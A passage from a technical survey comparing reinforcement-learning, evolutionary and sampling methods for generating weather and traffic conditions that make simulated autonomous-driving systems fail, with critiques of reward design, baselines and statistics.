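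The researchers trained a separate agent for each formula and each weather record, twelve in all. Each agent trained on 40,000 observed states, or about 33 hours of simulated driving at 3 seconds a step. They then ran each agent 20 times on each of four roads.

The agent rewarded for time-to-collision did best overall. It even produced more jerk than the agent rewarded for jerk, apparently because hard braking and crashes occur together. The agent rewarded for jerk produced the most varied tests.

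Lu and colleagues compared DeepQTest with random commands and with a greedy strategy, which tries every command, rewinds the simulator after each, and keeps the one with the highest immediate reward. The agent with the time-to-collision reward caused a collision in 256 of 320 drives (80%). The paper plots the baselines' average number of collisions, and its tables give the chance that a run of the agent beats a run of each baseline, counting ties as half. For collisions, this chance was 0.784 against random commands and 0.834 against the greedy strategy. If the baseline drives also stopped at the first collision, those figures correspond to collision rates of about 23% for random commands and 13% for the greedy strategy.

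The greedy strategy did no better than chance, possibly because a collision often needs preparation, such as placing a vehicle that blocks Apollo's escape several seconds later. Reinforcement learning takes such later effects into account, so this result is the best evidence in these studies that learning a policy is useful. But the evidence only covers pedestrians and vehicles, because neither the agent nor the baselines could change the weather.

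The same results also show how little the weather contributed. The table gives the number of drives that ended in a collision, out of 20 on each road:

| Recorded weather | Road 1 | Road 2 | Road 3 | Road 4 | Total out of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, 8 am | 16 | 15 | 14 | 17 | 62 |
| Rain, 8 pm | 16 | 17 | 13 | 15 | 61 |
| Clear, 8 am | 16 | 16 | 18 | 17 | 67 |
| Clear, 8 pm | 17 | 17 | 16 | 16 | 66 |

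Collisions were slightly more common in clear weather (133 in 160 drives) than in rain (123), but the difference could easily be chance. Collision counts were also almost the same by day and by night. Apollo's lidar and radar may have compensated for poor camera images, or the agents may have caused crashes too sudden for any driver to avoid in any weather. Each of the four records had its own agent, so isolating the effect of weather would have required replaying one agent's commands under all four.

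### How many of DeepCollision's crashes were realistic

Lu and colleagues also ran DeepCollision 20 times on each road and checked whether its tests were realistic, using their own limits on weather and time and minimum distances for new objects. Half of its 64 collisions on the first two roads met these constraints, but only 4 of 243 did on the other two. All of DeepQTest's collisions met them. DeepQTest also reached collisions sooner, after 7 to 16 seconds on average, depending on the road and the weather, while DeepCollision needed 18 to 30 seconds to reach a realistic one.

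DeepQTest's perfect record follows from its design, since the researchers built the same limits into it. The more useful finding is that an agent without those limits does badly on realism. Tests were unrealistic when the time of day jumped, the weather changed suddenly, or a new object appeared too close to the car or overlapped with it. The paper doesn't break down the collisions by kind, so it is unclear how many were due to weather. On the last two roads, where Apollo had to turn at a junction, DeepCollision caused many of its collisions by placing an obstacle in front of the car during the turn.

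### MORLOT and several requirements at once

These agents all pursue one kind of danger. But a driving system has to meet many requirements, such as staying in its lane, obeying signals and avoiding pedestrians, and an agent that has learned to cause one violation gains little by looking for others. MORLOT, a method by Haq and colleagues, addresses this problem. As Lu and colleagues describe it, MORLOT uses reinforcement learning to generate sequences of environmental changes that lead to violations, and a multi-objective search to select the changes that violate as many different requirements as possible.

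MORLOT's separate objectives have the same purpose as VerifAI's bandit sampler, which spread its tests over more kinds of failure than cross-entropy search did, but MORLOT chooses its changes during the drive. Separate objectives would help a weather agent only if different requirements failed in different weather. If dense fog caused every violation, all the objectives would lead the agent to dense fog.

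### GENESIS-RL

*GENESIS-RL* (Yang, Beck and colleagues, 2024) returned control of the weather to the agent but limited how fast it could act. Two of the researchers, Joe Beck and Subhadeep Chakraborty, also worked on the tests that put a Toyota running openpilot on rollers. The team posted the paper in March 2024 and presented a peer-reviewed version at a conference on vehicle validation in Pittsburgh that October.

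The agent's state is a camera image. At each step it can change five settings, each by at most 5% of its range. The vehicle detects other cars with YOLOv5s, a small, fast relative of the detector that Hamdi and colleagues tested. The aim was to find natural-looking conditions that cause both detection errors and dangerous driving.

The agent learns by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used actor-critic method that keeps each update to the policy small. PPO compares how likely the new policy is to take an action with how likely the old one was, as the ratio

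ρ = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s).

It then maximizes the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),

where A is how much better the action turned out than the critic expected, and "clip" holds ρ between the two limits. With ε at 0.2, a common choice, an action that had a 10% probability and did well earns no further credit once its probability reaches 12%. This keeps one lucky crash from rewriting the whole policy. It matters for a weather agent because the same change of weather may cause a crash in one drive and nothing in the next.

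Yang and colleagues trained the agent for 40,960 steps in one simulated town and tested it on 50 scenes in another. Using a second town strengthens the design because it tests whether the agent learned about weather and not just about one set of streets. For each scene, they computed violation scores, which measure how badly the vehicle broke the safety rules, and compared the agent's weather with clear weather and random weather. They concluded that the method was effective, but with only 50 scenes, a failure rate near one half would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the test could confirm only large differences.

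The agent relied on rain and fog. The drives produced three kinds of collision, so the agent, unlike some of the generators, had not learned to repeat a single crash.

When the state is a camera image, fog obscures the agent's view as well as the detector's. In thick fog, the agent cannot see where the other cars are, so it cannot time its next change. The paper's results cannot settle this difficulty. DeepQTest's agent would be less affected because it also receives lidar data and the vehicle's own measurements. A single image also doesn't show the vehicle's speed, which affects the size of the reward.

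### What GENESIS-RL's reward encourages

The reward combines a term for detection with a term for breaking safety rules. The detection term is 1 if the detector misses a car and falls to 1/e, or 0.37, if it detects the car perfectly. The other term uses a logarithm. A collision at v metres per second earns ln(1 + 500v), and driving too close to an obstacle also earns a reward that depends on speed. The table lists the values for some typical steps:

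| What happens in one step | Reward |
|---|---|
| The detector recognises a car perfectly | 0.37 |
| The detector misses a car | 1 |
| The vehicle has a collision at 1 metre per second | 6.2 |
| The vehicle drives within 5 metres of an obstacle at 10 metres per second | 6.9 |
| The vehicle has a collision at 10 metres per second | 8.5 |

Before the first crash, the detection term gives the agent small rewards for confusing the detector, which guide it towards weather in which crashes are more likely. A graded safety score guides a search in the same way.

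The sizes of the rewards cause problems, however. The agent earns 0.63 more when the detector misses a car than when it detects one, so one collision at 10 metres per second is worth about 13 steps of missed detection. If fog blinds the detector for 200 steps, the agent gains 126, about as much as from 15 collisions. The surest way to earn that is to make the fog as thick as possible as early as possible and keep it that way. The agent therefore has little reason to learn when to change the weather, although timing is the main advantage of changing it during a drive. The reward is also consistent with the agent's reliance on rain and fog, although those conditions may simply be the most dangerous.

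Because of the logarithm, a collision's severity has little effect on the reward. A collision at 10 metres per second carries 100 times the energy of one at 1 metre per second, but its reward is only 37% higher. Doubling the speed of any collision adds about 0.7, roughly as much as one extra missed detection. A tester who cares about injuries would want the reward to rise more steeply with speed.

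An agent could earn more reward by keeping the vehicle close behind another car than by making the two collide. A single step within 5 metres of an obstacle at 10 metres per second earns more than a slow collision, and two such steps earn 13.8, compared with 8.5 for a collision at the same speed. The closeness and collision rules share one logarithm, so breaking both at once adds little.

If a collision ends the drive, the agent also loses any later reward. Even with perfect detection, it receives 0.37 for each step with a car in view. Without discounting, 24 such steps give more reward than a collision at 10 metres per second, so early in a long drive the agent would have a reason to avoid the crash it was supposed to find. Subtracting 0.37 from the detection term would remove this incentive, since perfect detection would then give no reward.

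Another weakness is that the agent earns reward for events it did not cause. Cars drive close together in ordinary traffic, and a detector misses some cars even in clear weather. Researchers could correct for this by also running each scene in clear weather and rewarding only the difference between the two runs. That would double the number of runs, but the reward would then measure the harm the weather caused.

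### Whether the changes are natural

Yang and colleagues call the conditions their agent produces naturalistic. The limit of 5% a step does rule out the instant changes that DeepCollision made, but fog can still go from none to full in 20 steps. How natural that is depends on how long a step lasts, which the paper does not state.

The air can turn from clear to the densest possible fog in one second if the agent acts 20 times a second, or in 20 seconds if it acts once a second. DeepQTest limits changes in fog to 10% an hour, so each step would have to last half an hour to comply, longer than most simulated drives. Even if the limit were several times looser, no plausible step length would meet it.

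A real car can drive into a fog bank or out of a tunnel within a few seconds, even though the weather around it has barely changed. But the fog or daylight is visible ahead, so a cautious system can slow down before reaching it. When an agent raises the fog setting for the whole scene, the fog thickens everywhere at once, without warning. Letting the agent place a fog bank at a fixed point on the simulated road would test the same failure more fairly.

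A limit on the rate of change also doesn't ensure that the resulting weather is likely. An agent can reach any combination of five settings in 20 steps, including combinations that never occur outdoors. Norden and colleagues ruled out rain from a clear sky by making rain depend on cloudiness, and a weather agent would need similar rules. Replaying recorded weather, as DeepQTest does, guarantees likely combinations but prevents a search. A compromise would be to penalize the agent for unlikely weather, using a base distribution that covers both how often each combination occurs and how weather changes over time.

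### The missing comparison with constant weather

*GENESIS-RL* compares its agent only with clear weather and random weather. Neither comparison shows whether changing the weather during a drive is worthwhile. The random baseline could also be weak. If it changes each setting by a random amount of up to 5% a step, after 20 steps a setting will typically have moved only about 13% of its range. It would seldom reach dense fog, whereas an agent that always moves in one direction can reach it in the same 20 steps.

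A better baseline would set the rain and fog to their maximum at the start of each drive and leave them there. It requires no training and might match the agent's scores, since the agent relied on those two settings. Cross-entropy search or Bayesian optimization over constant weather would be an even stronger test. If an average drive lasted 200 steps, the agent's training budget would cover about 205 drives, enough for one or two rounds of cross-entropy search with ten settings, or several more rounds with five. Tests comparing reinforcement learning with cross-entropy search appeared in 2026.

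A tester can also check each failure by repeating the drive with the weather held constant at its values from the moment of the crash. If the vehicle crashes again, the speed of the change was not the cause, and a simpler search over constant weather could have found the same failure. If the vehicle drives safely, the agent has found a failure that no such search could find, and the tester then has to judge whether real weather could change that fast.

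## 2022–2026: Learned search compared with simpler search

A method that learns needs some simulated drives for training before it can reduce the number needed to find failures, so the fair measure is how many failures it finds per hour of simulation, including training. The clearest test would give a weather agent, an imitation-based generator and cross-entropy search the same weather settings, driving software and number of hours. A limited literature search found no such study. Published comparisons combine weather with traffic or leave weather out, and several do not count training time.

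### Searching near the last failure

A tester can use earlier results without training anything, by looking again near a bad one. *Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2022) introduced a method of this kind, random neighbourhood search:

1. Draw a vector of settings at random from the full ranges.
2. Simulate the drive and compute its score.
3. If the score is bad enough, draw the next vector from the region around this one.
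4. Otherwise, draw from the full ranges again.

In their ANTI-CARLA study, Ramakrishna and colleagues compared it with plain random sampling. The system under test was Learning by Cheating, a camera-based network that had learned to copy a "teacher" program with access to the simulator's internal data. It had scored 100% on CARLA's original benchmark. The search varied cloudiness, rain, the sun's altitude from 0 to 90 degrees, and the amount of traffic. A test counted as a failure if the car collided, broke a traffic rule or did not finish its route. Each method ran 100 tests in each of two simulated towns:

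| | Town 3, random | Town 3, neighbourhood | Town 5, random | Town 5, neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 17 | 27 | 13 | 21 |
| Tests with a collision | 9 | 13 | 7 | 10 |
| Total time (minutes) | 325 | 384 | 140 | 176 |
| Failures per hour | 3.1 | 4.2 | 5.6 | 7.2 |

Neighbourhood search found about 60% more failures per test, but only about 30% more per hour, because its tests took 18% longer in one town and 26% longer in the other.

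With so few failures, the gap could be chance. The usual check divides the difference between two failure rates by its standard error:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(2p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the average of the two rates and n is the number of tests per method. A z above 1.96 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. Town 3 gives a z of 1.7 and town 5 gives 1.5, so neither reaches that level. Pooling the towns gives 48 failures against 30 in 200 tests each, and a z of 2.3.

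The formula assumes that the tests are independent, but neighbourhood search makes some of them similar by design. If its 200 tests carried only as much information as 100 independent ones, the pooled z would fall to 1.9. The evidence is weaker for collisions alone (23 against 16) and for failures per hour, with z about 1.2 for each. This experiment is too small to establish that neighbourhood search is better than random sampling, though it may well be.

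The failures it found also fell into clusters, while those from random sampling were scattered. Ramakrishna and colleagues count this as an advantage, because a cluster suggests a common cause. But the clustering also means the 18 extra failures may be repeats of problems the search had already found.

What counts as a failure can also change a comparison. The researchers ran the 100 random tests from town 5 on a second driving system, TransFuser, which combines a camera with lidar. TransFuser failed 23 times, against 13 for Learning by Cheating, but most of its failures were timeouts, in which the car stopped and did not finish. It had far fewer collisions, so counting only collisions would have reversed the ranking.

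### Evolutionary search with a trained guide

An evolutionary search keeps a population of vectors, selects those scored as most dangerous and combines them into new ones. EpiTESTER, which Lu and colleagues used to vary sun altitude, fog and eight traffic settings, adds a neural network. The network uses camera and lidar data from the scene to estimate how much each setting contributes to danger. The search then uses these estimates to change some settings more often than others. The researchers call this gene silencing, after the biological process that switches genes off.

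They tested Interfuser, which then ranked first on CARLA's public leaderboard. They compared EpiTESTER with an ordinary genetic algorithm and with a version of EpiTESTER that lacked the trained network, so that every setting had the same 50% chance of being silenced. Each method ran ten times on each of four roads, with 1,000 drives per run. They then repeated the vector from each run 30 times to allow for chance.

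The paper compares methods by the same measure as the DeepQTest study, the chance A that a drive from one scores higher than a drive from the other. A drive either has a collision or does not, so A also gives the difference between the two collision rates, which is 2A − 1. The table shows how many percentage points EpiTESTER's collision rate was above each baseline's:

| Road | Above the genetic algorithm | Above equal probabilities |
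|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 7 |
| 2 | 40 | 15 |
| 3 | 23 | 0 |
| 4 | 32 | 1 |

On average, EpiTESTER beat the genetic algorithm by 32 points, but it beat the version without the trained network by only 6. Most of the gain therefore came from the simpler part of the method. (The paper's combined results for all four roads suggest the opposite, but they don't fit the results for the separate roads, and the two baselines appear to have changed places.)

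Training the network also took many extra drives. Lu and colleagues first collected about 25,000 random samples and kept the roughly 5,000 in which the car came within 5 metres of something. Collecting all 25,000 took as many drives as 25 runs of either baseline. Spread over the 40 runs in the experiment, they add 625 drives to each run of 1,000. A tester doing only one run would need about 26,000 drives in total.

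The study's trained network was less likely to change sun altitude and fog than to change the traffic settings. It was most likely to change the other car's sideways distance from the vehicle under test, with a probability close to 1. In effect, the search had learned mainly where to put another car, so the study provides less evidence about weather than its list of settings suggests.

### A baseline that missed its own collisions

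Haq and colleagues' method, MORLOT, searches for violations of several safety requirements at once and had appeared to beat random testing. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment and found that the advantage came from how the software counted collisions.

The test used CARLA and an early version of TransFuser. At each step, MORLOT picks one of 17 small changes. Four control the throttle and steering of the car ahead, and the others move a pedestrian or change the fog, the rain or the sun's altitude. Each method had 20 runs on each of three routes, with four hours per run, including any time spent learning.

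An option in the original code, at first undocumented, determined how the random baseline detected collisions. With its default value, the code counted a collision only if the computed distance between two objects fell to zero. In most collisions the distance came close to zero without reaching it, so the baseline got no credit. For MORLOT, the code set the distance to zero whenever the simulator's collision sensor responded. The table gives the average number of violations per run:

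| Route | MORLOT | Random, distance only | Random, with sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.2 | 1.7 | 6.2 |
| Left turn | 16.4 | 5.5 | 15.4 |
| Right turn | 5.5 | 1.1 | 5.3 |

With the same sensors, random testing did as well as MORLOT. Giamattei and colleagues found two reasons why MORLOT had learned so little. It stores what it learns in a table with one row for each exact combination of 19 measurements, such as positions and speeds. The same combination almost never occurs twice, so it could seldom use what it had stored. It also spent much of its time trying to make the car hit fixed objects, because that goal kept giving high rewards even though no run achieved it.

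The researchers then replaced the table with a neural network, using deep Q-learning (described earlier), and gave the agent the single goal of causing a collision with the car ahead. The agent caused about twice as many collisions as random testing on the straight route and the right turn, but fewer on the left turn. Its reward rose as the two cars got closer, and on the left turn it learned to bring them close together without a crash.

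This result is the best evidence so far that a learned search with weather among its actions can beat random testing within a fixed number of hours, because the four hours included the time spent learning. But weather may have contributed little, since the crashes happened when the car ahead stopped partly in the path of the vehicle under test. On the two routes where the agent did well, it had learned to drive that car into roadside obstacles, leaving the car's rear in the lane.

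### Reinforcement learning against cross-entropy search

In *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026) used Scenic and VerifAI to compare reinforcement learning with cross-entropy search, a stronger baseline than random testing. They varied driving manoeuvres but not weather. An attacking car had to make the vehicles behind it violate their safety distance while staying safe itself. Those vehicles used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, and a standard lane-changing rule.

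The agent was a soft actor-critic, an actor-critic method that also rewards the policy for staying partly random. It received 346 numbers, made up of readings from several lidar scanners, and set the attacker's acceleration and steering continuously. Cross-entropy search instead chose values for a manoeuvre that a person had written in advance. The table gives averages over four repetitions of 1,000 simulations. The last column combines the two before it:

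| Road | Method | Failures per 1,000 | Seconds per simulation | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single lane | Cross-entropy | 528 | 3.6 | 528 |
| Single lane | Reinforcement learning | 104 | 7.3 | 51 |
| Several lanes | Cross-entropy | 118 | 2.2 | 193 |
| Several lanes | Reinforcement learning | 155 | 7.2 | 77 |

The agent was more sample-efficient on the multi-lane road, as Chang and colleagues say, but per unit of time, cross-entropy search found about 2.5 times as many failures there and about ten times as many on the single-lane road.

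The result by time may not carry over to weather tests. The agent's simulations took about 5 seconds longer on that road. If each drive took 3.25 minutes, as in ANTI-CARLA's slower town, an extra 5 seconds would only reduce the agent's lead from 31% per simulation to 28% per hour.

That calculation still leaves out training, and the paper does not report the amount of training used. Cross-entropy search learns during the 1,000 simulations, while an agent has usually trained beforehand. If the agent trained for 1,000 drives and none of the failures from training counted, it would need about 3,200 more drives, at the rates in the table, to find as many failures as a cross-entropy search that had been running from the start.

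The evidence on the quality of the failures is mixed. Chang and colleagues conclude that the agent's failures were more realistic, because the attacker's driving differed less from an ordinary driver's. On both roads, though, the difference between the methods was smaller than the standard deviation across repetitions. The risk score, which reflects factors such as speed and braking at the collision, was higher for the agent's failures on the multi-lane road and for cross-entropy search's failures on the single-lane road. The agent covered the range of failures slightly better on the single-lane road, but the two coverage measures gave conflicting results on the multi-lane road.

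### Many improbable failures or a few probable ones

A method can also find many failures by creating conditions that would rarely occur. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) compares adaptive stress testing with diffusion-based sampling on the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulated scene, a vehicle cuts in front of the truck.

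The search added errors to the truck software's estimate of the other vehicle's position. It did not change the weather or that vehicle's actual movements. The researchers defined a base distribution for these errors, with a standard deviation that grows with distance. For a vehicle 50 metres ahead, the standard deviation along the road is 2 metres. Fog or glare might cause such errors in a real perception system, but the study does not link any of them to weather.

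Adaptive stress testing trains a reinforcement learning agent to find the most likely errors that cause a crash. At each time step the agent adds an error a and receives the reward log p(a), where p is the base distribution, so less probable errors earn a lower reward. If the drive ends without a collision, the agent also receives a penalty that increases with the smallest distance between the vehicles. Here the agent was again a soft actor-critic.

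| | Random sampling | Adaptive stress testing | Diffusion-based sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | none | 1,000 drives, 8.9 hours | 1,000 drives, 13.0 hours |
| Evaluation | 2,000 drives, 26.2 hours | 300 drives, 5.5 hours | 300 drives, 3.9 hours |
| Failure rate in evaluation | 0% | 94.6% | 3.1% |
| Collisions per hour, training included | 0 | 80 | 2 |
| Average log-probability of a failure | no failures | −2,870 | −1,491 |

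Adaptive stress testing found about 40 times as many failures per hour as the diffusion model, but its failures were much less probable, as the last row shows. A log-probability lower by 1,379 means that the errors behind a typical stress-testing failure were about 10⁶⁰⁰ times less probable under the base distribution. Longer drives could explain part of this difference, since log-probability is summed over time steps, but even a small fraction of the difference would make such failures irrelevant to ordinary driving. The diffusion model's failures were about as probable as ordinary random drives.

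The stress-testing agent had not found the best solution to its problem. The diffusion model showed that more probable errors could also cause collisions, and those collisions would have earned the agent a higher reward. The penalty for a drive without a collision was at least 5,000, so nearly any crash earned more reward than none. The agent found one pattern of errors that worked and repeated it, including a shift to the right that the collision did not require. Adaptive stress testing had also repeated one kind of failure on the simulated moon lander.

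Both methods still found failures, while random sampling found none in 2,000 drives. That result suggests the true failure rate is probably below 0.15%, and the diffusion model found failures at no less than 20 times that rate. The stress-testing agent could also be reused without more training. When the researchers moved the vehicle's cut-in point 5 metres in either direction, the trained agent caused a collision in every drive.

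### What a fair comparison must hold equal

A method's total budget should include everything it needs before it produces results. *Dynasto* (2026), which trains a reinforcement learning agent and then searches for starting positions that suit it, includes the training in its budget. Each method in its experiments gets 4,000 steps, and *Dynasto* uses 3,000 of its own for training. The same rule would have added the 25,000 random samples to EpiTESTER's budget.

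Comparisons of search methods should also count the simulated drives used for tuning. Before their main experiment, Warner and colleagues tried 15 configurations of the stress-testing agent for 300 drives each. These 4,500 drives were more than three times as many as the agent's training and evaluation used together. The agent caused a collision in 96% of drives with one learning rate and in 3% with another. Cross-entropy search also has settings to tune, such as the elite fraction, but usually fewer.

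Training an agent or generator may be worth the effort if the tester can reuse it many times. A comparison should then state how many roads or software versions each training run covers, and test whether the agent still works on them. Otherwise, a method that needs 10,000 training drives for each software update looks as efficient as one that needs them only once.

Hours are a better unit than drives for comparing searches, because methods differ in how long they take to choose each test. *SAGA* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports the computing time each method needs to cause a collision in half of the scenarios. Its own method follows the slope of the danger score and reached a collision rate of 86% with one attacking car, compared with 68% for the best closed-box search, a relative of cross-entropy search called CMA-ES. *SAGA* searches over the paths of other cars, and it needs access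 to the inside of the driving software to calculate the slope. A tester of a commercial system might not have this access, so a fair comparison should also give each method the same information.

For a fair comparison, the methods need the same range of conditions. If a weather agent finds more failures than a search over constant weather, the reason may be that it can change the weather during a drive, not that it learns. To separate the two effects, a tester could let cross-entropy search choose a short sequence of fog levels, such as one for every 5 seconds.

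A measure of diversity should not increase when a search finds the same failure again. One practical test is to fix the cause of one failure, rerun all the recorded drives and count how many still fail.

Estimating how likely the failure conditions are requires a base distribution for weather, which few of these studies have. Without one, a method that always returns midnight fog at maximum density can rank first on failures alone.

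A crash that even perfect driving could not prevent should not count against the software. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, argue that many test methods create such crashes and count them anyway. Four of the diffusion model's nine collisions with the truck were unavoidable by the researchers' own criterion, because the truck would have had to brake harder than it physically could. A search that rewards only crashes will tend to favour such cases. In a weather search, the equivalent would be fog that appears when the car can no longer stop.

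Li and colleagues also tested eight openly available driving systems and found that most behave inconsistently. A system might pass a difficult test and fail an easier one of the same kind. This affects neighbourhood search and cross-entropy search more than random sampling, because both rely on settings close to a failure being likely to fail too. A method that does well on one driving system may therefore do badly on another, so a comparison on a single system cannot show which method is better in general.

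Each failure needs repeating, as Lu and colleagues did. Each search also needs repeating from a new random start, since a single run may find a bad region early by chance. *Dynasto* repeats each search at least ten times and tests the differences statistically.

A company could run such an experiment on weather. Testing five methods with 1,000 drives each, repeated ten times, would require 50,000 drives. At 3.25 minutes a drive, that would take 113 days on one machine or a little over a day on 100 machines.

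## 2019–2026: Which conditions have been found to matter most

Depending on the test, researchers have found fog, rain, darkness, sunlight or standing water to be the most harmful condition. They disagree partly because they measure harm in different ways. A count of failures per hour doesn't show which weather a developer should work on first.

Perception loss is how much a condition reduces what the software can detect. Crash risk is how often drives in that condition end in a crash. Crash share is the fraction of all expected crashes that happen in that condition, so it also depends on how common the condition is. The invented figures below are for a car that detects obstacles at 60 metres in mild weather:

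| | Fog | Rain | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection distance (metres) | 20 | 45 | 30 |
| Crashes per 10,000 drives in this condition | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Share of all drives | 1% | 15% | 5% |
| Crashes in this condition per million drives of all kinds | 2 | 60 | 30 |

Fog degrades perception the most, low sun carries the highest crash risk, and rain accounts for the largest share of crashes. All three could be true of the same real car. Its software can easily recognise thick fog, so a cautious planner slows down, but the car may drive into glare at full speed. Rain is less dangerous than low sun but three times as common.

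Crash share also includes crashes that the weather did not cause. If this car crashes once in 10,000 drives in mild weather, 15 of the 60 crashes in rain would have happened anyway. In a million drives across all conditions, 79 crashes would happen in mild weather, more than in rain, because most drives take place in mild weather.

A tester can measure perception loss from images alone. Measuring crash risk requires complete drives, and crash share also requires a base distribution for the weather. Most published rankings therefore cover only perception loss or crash risk.

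### A stop sign in 2,028 scenes

Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, measured perception loss for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In CARLA, a car drove along a straight road towards a stop sign at a constant 30 mph. Its camera images went to five object detectors: YOLOv8, YOLOv9, RT-DETR and two versions of DETR. All five had learned from COCO, a large public set of everyday photographs. The first set of tests used three levels of each weather setting:

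| Setting | Levels |
|---|---|
| Cloudiness | 0, 33, 67 |
| Precipitation | 0, 33, 67 |
| Fog density | 0, 33, 67 |
| Sun azimuth (degrees) | 0, 120, 240 |
| Sun altitude (degrees) | −10, 23, 57 |

The researchers tested every combination of these levels with four degrees of occlusion, from a fully visible sign to one largely hidden by other objects, for a total of 972 scenes (3⁵ × 4). A second set of 1,056 scenes covered CARLA's full ranges and added trees, bushes, pedestrians, graffiti and altered signs.

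Each of the five detectors gives a probability that the stop sign is present, and the researchers count anything below 0.20 as zero. They then calculate the mean and standard deviation across the detectors. They use the standard deviation to measure sensitivity, because it is high when the detectors disagree.

They also set a safety test. The mean has to reach 0.75 before the car comes within its stopping distance of the sign, and it has to stay there. The stopping distance in metres is

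s·r / 3.6 + s² / (250·f),

where s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction. At 30 mph, with a reaction time of 1 second and a friction of 0.75 for dry asphalt, this gives about 26 metres. The tests used 25.55.

Fog density and sun altitude had the largest effects. Denser fog lowered YOLOv8's probabilities at every degree of occlusion. Sensitivity was highest at a fog density of 67 with the sun 10 degrees below the horizon. The paper presents the ranking in graphs and heat maps for YOLOv8 and reports that the other detectors followed similar trends. It doesn't give a number for each setting, so it is unclear how much larger the effects of fog and sun altitude were than the effect of rain.

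In the first set, sun altitude has an effect because of darkness, not glare. None of the three altitudes tested is between 0 and 23 degrees, where the sun could shine straight into the camera.

The test is also too easy to pass in rain, because it uses a stopping distance of 25.55 metres for every scene. With the researchers' own friction figure of 0.25 for wet asphalt, the distance would be 51 metres. A detector that recognises the sign at 30 metres in heavy rain therefore passes, although a real car would stop 21 metres past the sign.

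Disagreement between detectors can also be a misleading measure. If three detectors report a probability of 0.9 for a sign and two report zero, the standard deviation is 0.44. If all five miss the sign, the standard deviation is zero, as it is when all five are certain. A ranking based on disagreement alone would therefore treat a condition that makes every detector fail as harmless. Vassilev and colleagues recognise this and describe a low mean with a low standard deviation as a systemic failure.

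### Weather compared with occlusion

The paper doesn't put weather and occlusion on a common scale, but it describes eight simulated scenes in detail. The last column shows how close the car was when the mean probability rose above 0.75 and stayed there:

| Sign | Weather | Mean at 25.55 metres | Lasting detection (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly behind an ambulance | Clear, sun at 23° | 0 | 13.5 |
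| Partly behind an ambulance | Rain 67, night | near 0 | 12.5 |
| Partly behind an ambulance | Rain 67, cloud 33, day | 0.05 | 11–12 |
| Partly behind an ambulance | Cloud 67, rain 33, fog 33, night | near 0 | 11–12 |
| Partly behind a tree | Cloud 100, rain 100, fog 57, sun at 10° | 0.70 | 8 |
| Altered colour and texture | Clear, sun at 75° | 0.40 | 8 |
| Altered colour and texture | Clear, sun at −10°, directly ahead | 0.40 | 8 |
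| Altered colour and texture | Fog 71, sun at 10° | 0.02 | 11–12 |

The ambulance was the main reason the sign was detected late in the first four scenes. Even in clear weather, the detectors did not recognise the sign until the car was 13.5 metres away. By the researchers' formula, braking alone takes 12.4 metres on dry asphalt, which leaves less than a tenth of a second to react. Rain, fog and darkness shortened the detection distance by only 1 to 2.5 metres. The ambulance may have blocked the view of the sign until the car was close, in which case the detectors could not have recognised it sooner in any weather.

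Fog had a much larger effect on detection of the altered sign. At the stopping distance, the mean was 0.40 in clear weather and 0.02 in fog. Yet the detectors achieved lasting detection earlier in fog, at 11 to 12 metres instead of 8, because in clear weather they repeatedly detected and lost the sign. Fog's apparent harm therefore depends on where along the approach the tester measures it.

The researchers describe the scene with the sun directly ahead as having severe glare, but its sun altitude is −10 degrees, which is below the horizon, so the scene is weak evidence about direct sunlight. The researchers picked all eight scenes as examples from more than 2,000, so they show what can happen but not what usually happens.

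### Training data changes the ranking

The high rank of fog may owe something to the photographs in COCO. In his thesis, Guo compared a detector trained on COCO with one trained on CARLA images of rain, fog, wet roads and night. He placed a red saloon car at distances of 5 to 120 metres and recorded the farthest one at which each detector recognised it. He tested the weather-trained detector both in the simulated towns it had learned from and in new ones. The table gives average distances over all conditions for two confidence thresholds, the probabilities at which the software counts a car as detected:

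| Detector | Threshold 0.25 | Threshold 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on COCO | 42 metres | 36 metres |
| Trained on simulated weather, new towns | 54 metres | 51 metres |
| Trained on simulated weather, familiar towns | 65 metres | 60 metres |

The COCO detector did worse in medium-density daytime fog than in any other medium-intensity condition, including rain at night. The weather-trained detector, when tested in familiar towns, did best in daytime fog. Its detection distance rose to more than 70 metres as the fog thickened to medium density. The fog may have helped by hiding the background and making a red car stand out, but Guo did not test this.

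Both detectors had their shortest distances on wet and rainy nights, about 20 to 25 metres for the COCO detector and 35 to 40 metres for the weather-trained one. Training on simulated weather thus removed most of the harm from fog but less of the harm from wet roads at night.

All five detectors that Vassilev and colleagues tested were trained on COCO, so their ranking of harmful conditions may not apply to a vehicle whose detector was trained on images of fog. A company that retrains its perception software should expect the ranking to change and would need to repeat the test.

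### Reflections that looked like obstacles

Perception tests usually count missed objects, but a driving agent from 2019 failed because it detected objects that were not there. *End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) describes the agent, which drove from a single front camera and won the camera-only track of a CARLA competition. An encoder network first learned to label each part of the image as road, pavement, road marking, traffic light, moving obstacle or background. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a driving policy on its internal features.

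For the NoCrash benchmark, the whole system was trained in one town under a fixed set of weathers and tested under others. The encoder mistook reflections of the sun on the ground for moving obstacles, so the policy braked indefinitely, as if a car were blocking the road. Most of the system's failures in the new weathers were timeouts of this kind.

The table gives the percentage of successful drives in the training town for this agent and for Learning by Cheating, the camera-based network that Ramakrishna and colleagues later tested:

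| Traffic | Agent, training weathers | Agent, new weathers | Learning by Cheating, training weathers | Learning by Cheating, new weathers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty roads | 100 | 36 | 97 | 87 |
| Regular traffic | 96 | 34 | 93 | 87 |
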